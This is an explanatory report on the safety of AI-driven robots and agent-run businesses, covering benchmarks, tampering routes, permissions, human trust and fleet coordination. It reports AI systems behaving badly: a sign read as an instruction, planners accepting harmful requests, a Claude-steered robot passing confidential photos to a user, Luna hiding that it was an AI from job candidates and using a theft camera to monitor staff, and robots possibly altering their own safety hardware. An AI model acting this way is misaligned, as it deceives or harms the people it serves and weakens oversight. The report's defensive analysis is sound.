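- **Timing.** Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time.
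- **The robot's own limits.** Models had to point to objects that a particular robot could handle safely, given limits such as 10 kilograms per arm. The best model broke the limits in 38.6 percent of cases and the worst in 75 percent.

Smaller models, the ones most likely to fit on a robot, generally did worse. Extra training on only 200 examples gave a Gemini robotics model the lowest violation rate in the study, so some of the weakness seems easy to fix.

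These models are a year old. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe commands to a policy, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when unsure. This is much closer to what the kitchen robot's planner does, but the announcement gives no scores.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report figures for related skills. Google's new planner identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, the average error means pouring about 50 millilitres of boiling water too much or too little. Hansen and Xu also report that the planner halted a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area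 was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the stop-for-people feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a site still needs a separate safety-rated system.

Tests of the policies themselves have gaps in their coverage of the most serious kitchen hazards. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) counts tasks that a policy completes unsafely, but it doesn't yet cover people nearby, heat damage or real spills. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 base scenarios and covers hazards in the instruction, in what the robot sees and in its movements.

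### Needless refusal

A robot that refused every request would score well on some safety benchmarks. In the ASIMOV-2.0 test of robot limits, a model commits a violation by pointing at an unsuitable object, so a model that pointed at nothing would score perfectly. Jindal and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking that their extra training didn't significantly change how accurately the model pointed.

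A robot can also do harm by not acting. Of the 319 proposed actions in the injury test, 157 would reduce or remove a risk and only 41 would increase it, so a robot that refused them all would leave many dangers in place.

Even a low rate of needless refusal becomes a nuisance over months. If 6 of the kitchen robot's 600 monthly tasks are hazardous, and the planner refuses 5 of those and 5 percent of the rest, it refuses about 35 tasks a month, about 30 of them harmless. The people working with the robot will soon learn to rephrase a request until it works. There seems to be a trade-off between safety and capability. Alt and colleagues cite a test called IS-Bench, in which prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but substantially less capable.

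The planner can reduce this problem by objecting to one step instead of the entire task. If asked to clean the sink with both products, it could use the bleach, leave the descaler in the cupboard and explain why. VESTABENCH and the tests by Yang and colleagues are useful because they include tasks with a safe solution, so a planner can't score well by doing nothing.

### How tampering can reach the robot

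Engineers usually separate safety, which concerns random faults, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues explain that the two overlap in a robot, because an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same error in its distance sensor. The robot must stop safely in both cases.

Unsafe instructions or tampering can reach an office robot by four main routes. A stranger can speak or write to the robot. A misleading sign in the camera's view can reach the planner as text, and the planner may treat it as an instruction. A thief with a colleague's password can send commands that look legitimate, and one with a remote helper's password might get direct control of the arm. Someone standing next to the robot can unplug it, cover a sensor or connect a device to it. Software agents also face the first three, but visitors can rarely touch the hardware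 they run on.

Researchers have made language-driven robots accept harmful instructions, and Sadhu and colleagues found that planners often failed to distinguish malicious requests from safe ones. The most important defences therefore have to work even when the planner accepts a harmful request.

### Permissions, signatures and logs

The gateway is a good place for permissions, since every command to the robot passes through it. *ARC* (2026) points out that a benchmark such as ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model but doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For the office kitchen, a reasonable set might be:

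| Who | What the gateway accepts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Stop | Everywhere |
| Visitors | Questions and simple requests, such as a glass of water | Kitchen |
| Staff | Ordinary chores | Kitchen and corridor |
| Site manager | Heat, cleaning chemicals and changes to the rules | Kitchen, after confirmation |
| Technician | Software changes | At the dock |

The gateway should take the person's identity from a login or a badge. A sign has neither, so the robot can use it as information, such as that the floor is wet, but not as authorisation. A voice is weak evidence of identity, so spoken requests should get only a visitor's permissions unless the speaker confirms the request another way. Anyone should be able to stop the robot. This means a prankster can stop it all day, but that is a much smaller problem than a stop command that fails because the robot doesn't recognise the voice.

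Permissions should also expire. A thief can do far less with a stolen password that works only for ordinary chores, during office hours, on one robot. Remote control of the arm could require someone on site to press a button first.

The manufacturer digitally signs each software update with its private key, and the robot rejects any update without a valid signature. The signature proves where the update came from, but a signed update can still be faulty. An attacker could also reinstall an old signed version with a known weakness. The robot should therefore accept only versions on a current approved list, which can include safe older versions so that the site can still roll back.

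If all this fails, the separate safety controller still limits speed and force, provided that nobody can change its settings through the planner or an ordinary update. But it can't recognise hazards such as bleach, and the cheapest protection against those is often a physical change to the room. A locked chemical cupboard and a cooker that switches itself off after 20 minutes will work whatever the planner does.

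Logs help people discover tampering and undo it. The robot should immediately send a copy of each log entry to another computer, so that someone with access to the robot can't erase it. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, which makes later changes easy to detect. Google DeepMind compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. One layer can stop what gets through another only if their holes are in different places. If the gateway, the updates and the logs share one administrator password, anyone who obtains it can tamper with all three.

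### The dispute over severe risk

Some researchers think capable models in general-purpose bodies pose dangers well beyond accidents and pranks. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues that an AI system pursuing a harmful goal, because someone has hijacked it or because its training went wrong, must currently persuade people to do the physical work. With a dexterous robot, it would no longer need to persuade anyone.

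The institute illustrates this with a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck near Miami airport. He waited, but the truck never came, and he went home. This is a poor example because the man didn't refuse, and the truck's absence would have stopped a robot too.

The institute's argument about onboard computing is stronger. A cloud provider can monitor how people use a model and cut off their access. Robots need much of their computing on board to avoid delays, and anyone who has the robot can then try to remove the model's safeguards. The institute also doubts that safeguards trained for conversation carry over to robots. In a test by Sharrock and colleagues, a Claude model steering a robot photographed confidential material and passed it to the user.

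Alt and colleagues add that a fleet of robots is hard to recall. Shutting it down could require visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes, while a permanent connection for remote shutdown is a target for attackers. They also worry that robots could alter their own safety hardware or eventually build other robots.

The best reply to this concern starts with how unreliable robots are at physical tasks. The institute itself accepts that today's AI systems would find it easier to get a person to do something than to do it with a robot. It puts typical success rates for robot models at 80 to 90 percent in controlled tests. At 90 percent per step, a robot would complete a twenty-step plan without help only 12 percent of the time, and if the plan were secret, it would have nobody to ask for help when a step failed.

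The severe scenarios are also less likely for now because humanoid fleets are small, their batteries last only a few hours, and anyone in the office can unplug their charging docks.

Poor dexterity, short battery life and the ability to cut the power each give only limited protection. Poor dexterity rules out elaborate plans but not simple harm. OpenVLA turned on a stove in a test where it couldn't complete a single feasible instruction. A robot with a few hours of battery life has enough time to start a fire. Cutting the power works well in a staffed office, but much less well in the home of someone who can't reach the robot.

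Much of the disagreement is about timing. The institute expects investment to solve robotic manipulation within years, before software-only AI can advance robotics research by itself. If safe software-only AI reached that point first, it could help solve the safety problem. Nobody has good evidence about which will come first. Both groups were launching organisations that depend on people taking the risk seriously, although this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

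With current hardware, the most plausible severe case is probably a malicious update that reaches thousands of robots at once, because it needs only movements they can already make. A manufacturer can limit this by releasing updates to a few robots at a time and signing the safety controller's software with a separate key. An office can make sure several people know where the dock's switch is.

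## Living and working beside the agent for months

A switch on the charging dock is useful only if someone notices that the robot needs to be turned off. Colleagues stop to watch the robot load a mug in the first week, but by the sixth month most walk past without looking, and some plan their day around it.

### After the novelty fades

Leite, Martinho and Paiva (2013) surveyed long-term studies of people and robots in *Social Robots for Long-Term Interaction*. They call an interaction long-term once people know the robot well enough that its novelty no longer affects how they see it. The time this takes varies. A colleague who meets the robot ten times a day may reach that point in two weeks, while a cleaner who comes on Fridays may need months.

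Interest can drop quickly. In 2004 Kanda and colleagues reported on a robot that spoke English with 119 first-graders and 109 sixth-graders at a Japanese elementary school for two weeks. Children crowded around it in the first week, but far fewer came in the second. But when Sung and colleagues gave robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households and followed them for six months, use took about two months to become stable, and a three-week pilot in the office kitchen would end well before that.

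The closest match to the kitchen robot is Snackbot, which delivered snacks in an American workplace. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee et al., 2012) describes a four-month run of the service, in which each employee used it for two months. Employees became polite to the robot and protective of it, and compared how it treated each of them, none of which was part of the delivery service.

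Owners may also keep a robot long after they stop using it. Zhao and McEwen gave a reading robot called Luka to 20 families in 2021. For *The Robot That Stayed* (2025), they went back to 19 of them, and 18 still had the robot, although the children had largely outgrown it. An office robot left unused may still have working cameras and an old password.

Outages become more disruptive as people come to rely on the robot's routines. If it clears the counter every afternoon, people stop washing their own mugs, and within a few months nobody remembers the old cleaning rota. A three-day wait for a spare part then leaves about 60 tasks undone, whereas in the first week people would have done them themselves.

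These robots cleaned, talked or delivered things, and none had an arm directed by a language model. So the studies are better evidence of people's habits than of how people will react to current machines.

### When trust outgrows reliability

The best-known experiment on excessive trust is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot led half the volunteers straight to a meeting room, but took the other half into the wrong room first and drove in circles. A fire alarm then sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although an exit sign marked the way the volunteers had come in.

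All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. In smaller follow-up tests, a researcher told five people that the robot had broken down, and all five still followed it. Another six saw it point into a dark room blocked by furniture. Two obeyed, two stayed beside the robot until a researcher fetched them, and only two left the way they had come in.

The groups were small, and even 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as 79 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Volunteers in a university building may also have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm. In the same team's earlier online simulations, people were much less willing to rely on a robot after it made a mistake, so the result may depend on urgency or on the robot being physically present.

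Booth and colleagues also found misplaced trust without an emergency in *Piggybacking Robots* (2017). Their robot asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot posed as a food delivery service, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. A plausible errand seems to have persuaded them even though the robot had no record of good behaviour. This matters at a permanent site because a stranger's robot could look much like the one everyone already knows.

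Supervisors tend to stop watching an agent that has a good record. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to catch the failures of an automated system while they did other tasks. People caught about 82 percent of failures when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about 33 percent when it stayed constant. The participants were students in short laboratory sessions, so the percentages may not carry over to a kitchen, but a robot that works smoothly for months has the same constant reliability under which the students missed most failures.

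Suppose a colleague reviews 20 of the robot's proposed actions a day and one in 200 is wrong, so they see a bad proposal about once every two weeks. If they catch a third of these, about 17 bad actions a year get through, compared with about 5 if they catch four fifths. Airports have a similar problem, and they insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. An office could add a recorded bad proposal to the approval queue once a week, as long as the robot could never carry it out.

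People can also trust a robot less than its reliability warrants. After it drops a colleague's favourite mug, several people may start washing up by hand, even if the fault has since been fixed. The robot's success rate would look unchanged because it includes only the tasks people still give it.

### Children who block and hit robots

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened when a humanoid robot on wheels was sent around a Japanese shopping centre. Children repeatedly stood in its way, even when it politely asked to pass. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it.

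The researchers used their observations to build a statistical model of when children were likely to abuse the robot, such as when several were around it and no parents were nearby. They combined this model with a simulation of how pedestrians move. When the predicted risk was high, the robot left the children and headed for an area with adults. This reduced abuse in a test at the same shopping centre.

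Nomura and colleagues asked 23 children, aged five to nine, why they had mistreated a robot. Many said they were curious or enjoyed it, and about half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing. Making a robot seem more alive may therefore not protect it.

Both studies took place at one shopping centre with one type of robot. Running away would also be a poor choice for a much heavier robot, since speeding up near small children is more dangerous than standing still. But if the robot stops, children soon learn that they can make it stop by jumping in front of it. In a public place, the safest response is probably to stop and call a member of staff. Adults mistreat robots less openly, but it happens in offices too, where strangers turned TritonBot's head and muted its microphone.

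### Cameras that never switch off

The kitchen robot needs its cameras to avoid people, so it can't turn them off when someone walks in. Suppose it stores one image every ten seconds, and a colleague spends six minutes a day in the kitchen. After 20 working days, the robot has 720 images of that person. It stored them only to keep track of mugs, but they also show when the colleague arrives, what they eat and whom they talk to.

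A robot in a home often records people who never agreed to it. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up in private social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to a contractor whose workers labelled them to train AI. iRobot said the people who took the machines had signed agreements and that the machines carried a sticker about video recording. But those agreements don't cover a housemate or a visiting child who didn't sign one, and people can easily miss a sticker on a robot so close to the floor.

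People who help a robot remotely can see into the home live. The robot maker 1X, for example, offers sessions in which an employee wearing a headset steers the owner's NEO, a household humanoid. 1X says owners must approve each session and can mark areas as off limits and have people blurred in the image. But the owner's approval doesn't cover anyone else in the home. A visible light that comes on whenever a person is watching remotely would at least let guests leave the room.

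In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal or household activity, but an office has to comply. It needs a legal basis for recording and has to tell people about it. Employees' consent is usually a weak basis because they can't easily say no to their employer. People can also ask the office to delete recordings of them. The office normally has to answer within a month, though it may refuse in some cases.

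Deleting a visitor's data is harder than deleting a file, because the robot's software may have copied or summarised it.

| Where the data may be | What deletion takes |
|---|---|
| Camera images | Erase the files, including backups |
| The robot's memory of events | Find every entry about the person, including those without a name |
| Learned routines, such as "someone eats here at 1 pm" | Recalculate the routine without that person |
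| Training recordings sent to the manufacturer | Ask the manufacturer, which may have passed them on |
| The policy's weights | Usually retrain the model without the recordings |

The last row is rarely practical for one visitor, so the office has to prevent the problem. It could have the robot itself blur faces before storing an image, keep most images for only a day or two, and send nothing to the manufacturer unless a person has selected it. The kitchen's planner has to account for the room being busy at 1 pm, but it can do that without identifying anyone.

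Keeping recordings only briefly makes accidents harder to investigate, since the log behind an irreversible action should be kept for months. A reasonable compromise is to keep those few recordings in a separate store that only two named people can open. Anyone who doesn't want to be recorded should be able to send the robot out of the room. Meanwhile, its stop function can use a laser scanner, which detects legs without capturing faces.

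### Two businesses run by agents without bodies

In 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, started a much longer experiment by putting AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Neither agent has a robot body, and people do all the manual work. The shop's agent, Luna, works through security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The café's agent, Mona, sends instructions to its staff on Slack.

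| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 10 April 2026 | Mid-April 2026 |
| Agent | Luna, based on Anthropic's Claude | Mona, based on Google's Gemini |
| Starting money | $100,000 | More than $21,000 |
| What people do | Open the shop, stock shelves, help customers | Make coffee and food, serve customers |
| What the agent does | Chooses goods, sets prices, plans shifts, hires staff | Orders supplies, plans the menu, hires staff |

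People did the physical work, so a robot's clumsiness can't explain the failures. The experiment is therefore useful evidence of how well an agent's memory and judgement work in a real place, and how the people there cope.

Andon's founders told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they wanted to learn what such an agent can and cannot handle. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees the shop mainly as marketing for Andon. The shop could serve both purposes. Andon funds and runs the experiment and chooses which logs to publish, so reports from visitors and staff are an important check on its account.

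The finances are poor in both places. Luna's balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, relaying TIME. Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. But rent is $7,500 a month and two full-time staff at $23 an hour would cost about $8,000, or about $510 a day together. The shop must also pay for goods and for running the model, so $500 a day in sales would not be enough.

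The café had taken in more than $5,700 by May but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to AP (2026). Much of the spending was on one-off setup costs, as Antena 3's *Prima cafenea din lume administrată de AI are probleme* notes, so it was too early to call the café a failure.

Later figures look worse and fit the pattern of fading novelty. In its early weeks the café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café recorded fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. Purchases on a typical day have fallen by more than 80 percent if every early customer bought something, and by more than 60 percent if only half did.

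The shop may never have drawn large crowds. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes finding few customers there as early as April. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written after 13 days, Luna reported growing revenue but conceded that curiosity about AI would not sustain a three-year lease.

### Eggs, candles and forgotten orders

Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the baristas explained that they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) quotes Andon's account of this and of Mona buying 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The staff put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and 9 litres of coconut milk, on a shelf that customers could see.

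Luna had similar trouble. *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it kept ordering candles, and that it bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the shop's bathroom and then listed them for sale. *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Luna's scheduling errors closed the shop for several days.

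Andon's Hanna Petersson attributes Mona's ordering mistakes to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona has no record of it. This explanation fits the repeated orders and the days when Mona bought too much bread or none in time. A stock list outside the model, with a limit on each item, would prevent many of those errors.

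That explanation fits the egg order less well, because Mona placed the order in the first week and had overlooked the room's lack of a stove, not forgotten an earlier purchase. An equipment list that the software checks before each order would have caught the mistake. Mona also applied for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back.

In both businesses, staff filtered out bad instructions. In the shop, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Carson could see what it was, but a robot arm working from the same camera images might have tried to pull it off. Giving Luna a body would remove the safety check that Andon's staff now provide,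 so something else would have to stop mistaken orders before the robot acted on them.

Suppliers and officials had no such protection. Mona often sent suppliers several e-mails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistakes. Willison considers it unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and thinks a person should approve outgoing actions that affect others. Approving every e-mail would be slow, but requiring approval seems reasonable for orders above a set amount, applications to public bodies and anything marked urgent.

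### Pay, disclosure and monitoring

Andon says that it formally employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and Fortune (2026) repeats this. Guaranteed pay is an important safeguard because it means Luna can't leave anyone unpaid by cancelling a shift. But staff earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web, which relays The New York Times. Barmann reports that two women earned $2 an hour less than Carson, who Luna said had more retail experience. That may be a fair reason, but outsiders can't check it without seeing how Luna weighed each person's experience.

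The accounts of whether Luna disclosed that it was an AI agree more closely. Andon reported in its launch post, summarised in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, that Luna sometimes didn't tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Luna told one candidate that it was an AI and had no face only after the candidate apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face. Andon can fix this by putting the disclosure in the job advertisement, where Luna can't leave it out.

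A barista at the café told AFP that the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Andon said that examining such problems was part of the experiment and that it would have stepped in if the salary had been too low. Andon could have prevented the night messages by holding everything Mona sent until the next shift.

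Other staff comments are warmer. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, barista Kajetan Grzelczak calls Mona a surprisingly good boss who gives him plenty of freedom. Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but he also told TIME that having an AI boss was "nauseating" and that he was there because he needed work. Staff who speak to reporters still work for Andon, which may make them more careful about what they say.

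Cameras also changed the relationship between Luna and its staff, because Luna used a camera meant to guard against theft to monitor employees. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that when an employee wrote that they were going out to another store, Luna told them to stop because nobody else was there. It then used the front-door camera to confirm that the shop was empty and recorded the incident as a performance problem. The complaint was fair, since the shop was open, but Luna's own instructions could also have left the sales floor unattended. It sometimes asked Carson to check things in the back, and he ignored these requests because he did not want to leave the floor.

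### The first dismissal

In August, Andon announced that for the first time it knew of, an AI boss had fired a human employee. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026) quotes the post, and the title of Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, also credits the agent. The logs show a more complicated sequence:

1. Luna wrote a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning.
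2. The handbook dropped out of its working memory. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna excused the lateness.
3. Andon asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna then recommended a verbal warning.
4. Andon told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place, and asked whether the employee was "really the right fit".
5. Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

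At that rate, the employee would have reached the handbook's limit after about four shifts, assuming the lateness was unexcused. The first failure was therefore that the agent didn't act for months. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would have acted much sooner.

Petersson also acknowledged to TIME that Andon's question was leading. A more accurate description is that Andon dismissed an employee after steering its agent towards recommending the dismissal. Barmann reached much the same view. Andon's statement that most models would have done the same is hard to assess from one case, especially one with so much prompting.

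The reports also differ on the warnings. Stan writes that Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. Mint quotes Luna as finding no earlier formal step on file. Both could be right if the warnings were informal or missing from the file, but an employee challenging the dismissal would need to know which warnings the company relied on. The person who supplied the missing facts also worked for the company that reviewed the decision, so the review was not independent.

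Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and might have been underqualified. Andon called that choice too quick. An agent that waits months and then hurries may need fixed review dates more than a stricter or kinder character.

### Who can stop the agent, and whose instruction wins

Anyone near the kitchen robot should be able to stop it moving. Stopping an agent like Luna takes more than an emergency stop button, because it acts through payments, messages and shift plans. The site needs a way to freeze each of these that people on the premises can use while the managers are asleep. In practice, Carson could ignore an instruction, which works when the instruction is about a coaster but is a risky way to treat an order from the boss.

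People will also disagree with each other. Suppose one colleague asks the robot to clear the table, and another wants the cups left for a meeting. If the latest instruction always wins, whoever speaks last controls the robot, and two stubborn people can make it carry the same cups back and forth. A better order of priority might be:

1. A request to stop or wait takes effect at once, whoever makes it.
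2. The site's safety rules come before any request.
3. The people whose bodies or belongings are involved can refuse for themselves.
4. The person responsible for the job decides the rest, and the robot tells the others.

Under these rules, the robot leaves the cups while someone asks the meeting's organiser. Pauses under the first rule need a time limit, because otherwise a colleague could block a job indefinitely. A pause might last ten minutes unless the responsible person extends it, but if someone paused the robot because of a danger, a person should check the scene before it resumes. The robot should not have to wait for a discussion before removing a pan from a hot stove.

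Staff should never have to step in front of a moving robot to object to what it is doing. In the earlier example, a wheeled robot needed 1.3 metres to stop safely, so a pause button beside the kitchen door is better than one on the robot's chest. Pressing the button should bring the robot to a stable stop and show what it was about to do. Staff can then stay where they are and type or say why they disagree. The system should send that objection to a named person, because a planner that has just made a mistake may generate a justification for it.

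Decisions about pay, shifts or dismissal need a slower version of the same process. The GDPR generally gives people in the European Union the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. A manager who only clicks "approve" would add little. The worker should see the evidence, including any camera images, and have a chance to respond to it before the decision takes effect. Someone who did not prompt the agent's recommendation should then decide.

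Emrah Karakaya of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm asked who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. An agent can't be fined or lose a licence, so the business has to answer that question before it opens. On each shift, one person should have the authority to refuse an order, close the kitchen and throw away food, and should know that the agent cannot overrule them.

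## Several robots in one place

If the office buys a second robot, the two machines have to share corridors, docks and jobs. Often nobody is around to decide which goes first, so they need a rule for everything they share.

| What they share | What can go wrong | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Two robots stop nose to nose | Keep to the right, and take turns where it's narrow |
| Chargers | Both drive to the last free dock, and one runs flat | Book a dock before leaving, lowest battery first |
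| Lifts | One robot drives in while another is coming out | The robot inside leaves first |
| Tasks | Both go for the same mug, or neither does | One list, on which a robot claims each task |
| Names of places | "The kitchen" exists on two floors | One list of names, matched to every robot's map |
| Objects | Both robots let go during a handover | The giver holds on until the receiver confirms its grip |

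A robot's claim on a task should expire. Otherwise, if one robot breaks down on the way to the dishwasher, it keeps the task and the other robot never does it.

Robots that use the same place names can still go to different spots if each has its own map. If one map is rotated 1 degree from the other, a spot 40 metres from the point where they line up will be off by about 70 centimetres. A robot told to wait beside a doorway may stop in the doorway instead.

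### A deadlock in a corridor

Suppose two robots enter a corridor from opposite ends, and it is too narrow for them to pass each other. When they meet, each waits for the other to clear the way, so neither ever moves. Engineers call this a deadlock. If you draw an arrow from each robot to the one it is waiting for, the arrows form a closed loop. Checking for such a loop can also reveal a deadlock in a jam of ten robots.

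One solution is to make each robot reserve the whole corridor before it enters. B then waits outside for the 40 seconds A takes to cross. But a robot travelling in the same direction as A has to wait just as long, although it could have followed a few metres behind.

The other solution is to let both robots enter and have the one with the less urgent job give way if they meet. Suppose B backs out at 0.25 metres per second with A following. That takes 40 seconds, and B then needs another 40 to cross. A arrives 20 seconds late and B 60 seconds late, so the total delay is 80 seconds, twice as long as with a reservation.

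Priority wastes much less time when the robots are going the same way, since the second one loses perhaps 4 seconds. If half of all encounters are head-on, the average time lost is 42 seconds with priority and 40 with reservation, which is practically the same. With priority, however, B can't back out if a third robot has followed it in, and a robot with unimportant jobs may have to give way all day unless its priority rises while it waits.

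*From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) describes SCALE, a warehouse fleet controller that decides the order of robots in advance but can change it. Suppose robot A is due to go through the corridor first, but someone holds it up for two minutes before it gets there. With a fixed order, robot B would wait 160 seconds. If neither robot has entered, SCALE can send B through first, and B is out of the way before A arrives.

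SCALE looks for closed loops in the robots' next few planned moves and makes new plans only for the robots involved. It also accounts for the floor area each machine sweeps as it turns, because a forklift needs far more room than a small robot that turns on the spot. Cao reports that throughput rose by more than 30 percent, and that the robots had no collisions or deadlocks in tests that included three days in a real warehouse. The warehouse trial was short, and the paper is a preprint.

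Cao also proves that the robots will never deadlock, provided that the planner finds a workable set of paths. The proof assumes that every robot eventually finishes its move. A robot that breaks down in the corridor blocks it until someone removes the robot, even though there is no loop of robots waiting for each other.

Cao accepts that reserving zones has one real advantage, explicit safety logic that is easy to certify. In an office with two robots, the wasted corridor space hardly matters, so reservation is probably the better choice.

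### Central control, negotiation and robots of different makes

SCALE and PHILIA are both central systems. SCALE uses one program to plan for the whole fleet, and PHILIA uses a single assistant to direct every robot. A central planner can take account of a queue at the lift before it sends another robot there, but every robot depends on the planner and the network. SCALE releases only a short stretch of each path at a time, so if the connection fails, a robot can finish that stretch safely and stop.

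The alternative is local negotiation, in which robots that are about to meet exchange plans and agree on how to avoid each other. This still works when the central computer is down. But two robots can easily reach an agreement that sends one of them into the path of a third.

Both approaches are harder with robots from different manufacturers, since each brand usually comes with its own map, commands and fleet software. *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other* (Wong, 2022) describes Changi General Hospital in Singapore, which had been using robots since 2015 and had at first built dedicated lifts for them. The hospital's chief executive, Ng Wai Hoe, said it could not keep doing that for every brand.

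The hospital helped develop RoMi-H, a healthcare version of the Robotics Middleware Framework, now called Open-RMF. Open-RMF is free software that connects robot fleets, lifts and doors. Each fleet has an adapter, a small program that translates between the shared system and the manufacturer's own commands. The fleets share their planned routes and negotiate when two routes conflict, so the design combines central and local control.

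Changi General Hospital's *Driving automation in and beyond healthcare* describes one robot, Temi-Bot, pausing at a lift to let out Missy-Bot, a robot of another make. The hospital also led the work on TR93, a Singaporean standard for the messages that robots exchange with lifts and automatic doors. The hospital's account is promotional and gives no figures for deliveries, delays or failures.

A team in Estonia reported its difficulties more openly. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022) describes a TIAGo robot that used the same framework to carry blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital. The two doors on its route were not connected to any computer, so the team built small motorised devices that swiped a key card or triggered the door's sensor. The devices ran out of power, and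 a key card hanging beside a door was a security risk.

The robot's map of the large building was skewed, and the team recommends mapping such a site in sections and joining them by hand. The software had no way to tell a robot to wait somewhere safe until a crowded hallway cleared. Laboratory staff had to leave their room to collect the samples.

The Tartu deployment shows that the framework can take a robot through a busy hospital, but it provides little evidence about coordination between robots, because only one robot worked there. The team tried robots of two makes together only in a test area. The team published no success rate.

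Adding robots also brings diminishing returns. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates fleets that share lifts and chargers, using real delivery requests and five building layouts. Two robots freed about 156 minutes of uninterrupted time per 100 beds each day, apparently for the staff who would otherwise make the deliveries. Four robots freed about 234 minutes, only 50% more. Queues for lifts and chargers probably explain part of this, and the rest may be because fewer late deliveries were left to improve.

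### One memory for all the robots

Feng and colleagues describe a cloud layer that connects a fleet to shared models, data and software updates. Robots can pool their observations in the same way. If people move the mug every 8 hours on average and one robot passes its shelf every 5 hours, the robot's record has a 54 percent chance of still being right just before the next pass. If five such robots pass at evenly spaced times and share what they see, the record is never more than an hour old, and its chance of being right stays above 88 percent.

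Pooling also helps find a faulty robot. If one machine consistently places objects 3 centimetres to the left of where the others do, its camera has probably shifted.

Mistakes spread between robots as easily as correct information, and sharing a mistake can delay its correction. Suppose one robot finds a trolley across a corridor and records the corridor as blocked. Someone moves the trolley ten minutes later, but by then every robot is taking a detour, so none of them sees that the corridor is clear. If the detour adds a minute and the fleet makes 200 such trips a day, the outdated entry wastes more than three hours of robot time daily. The entry needs an expiry time, after which one robot checks the corridor.

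Confirmation by several robots makes an entry more trustworthy only if each robot has looked for itself. Five robots that have read the same entry and repeated it provide no more evidence than one, so the memory should record which robot made the original sighting. Even separate sightings may share an error. If all the robots run the same vision model and it mistakes a glass door for an opening, a sighting by another of them adds very little evidence.

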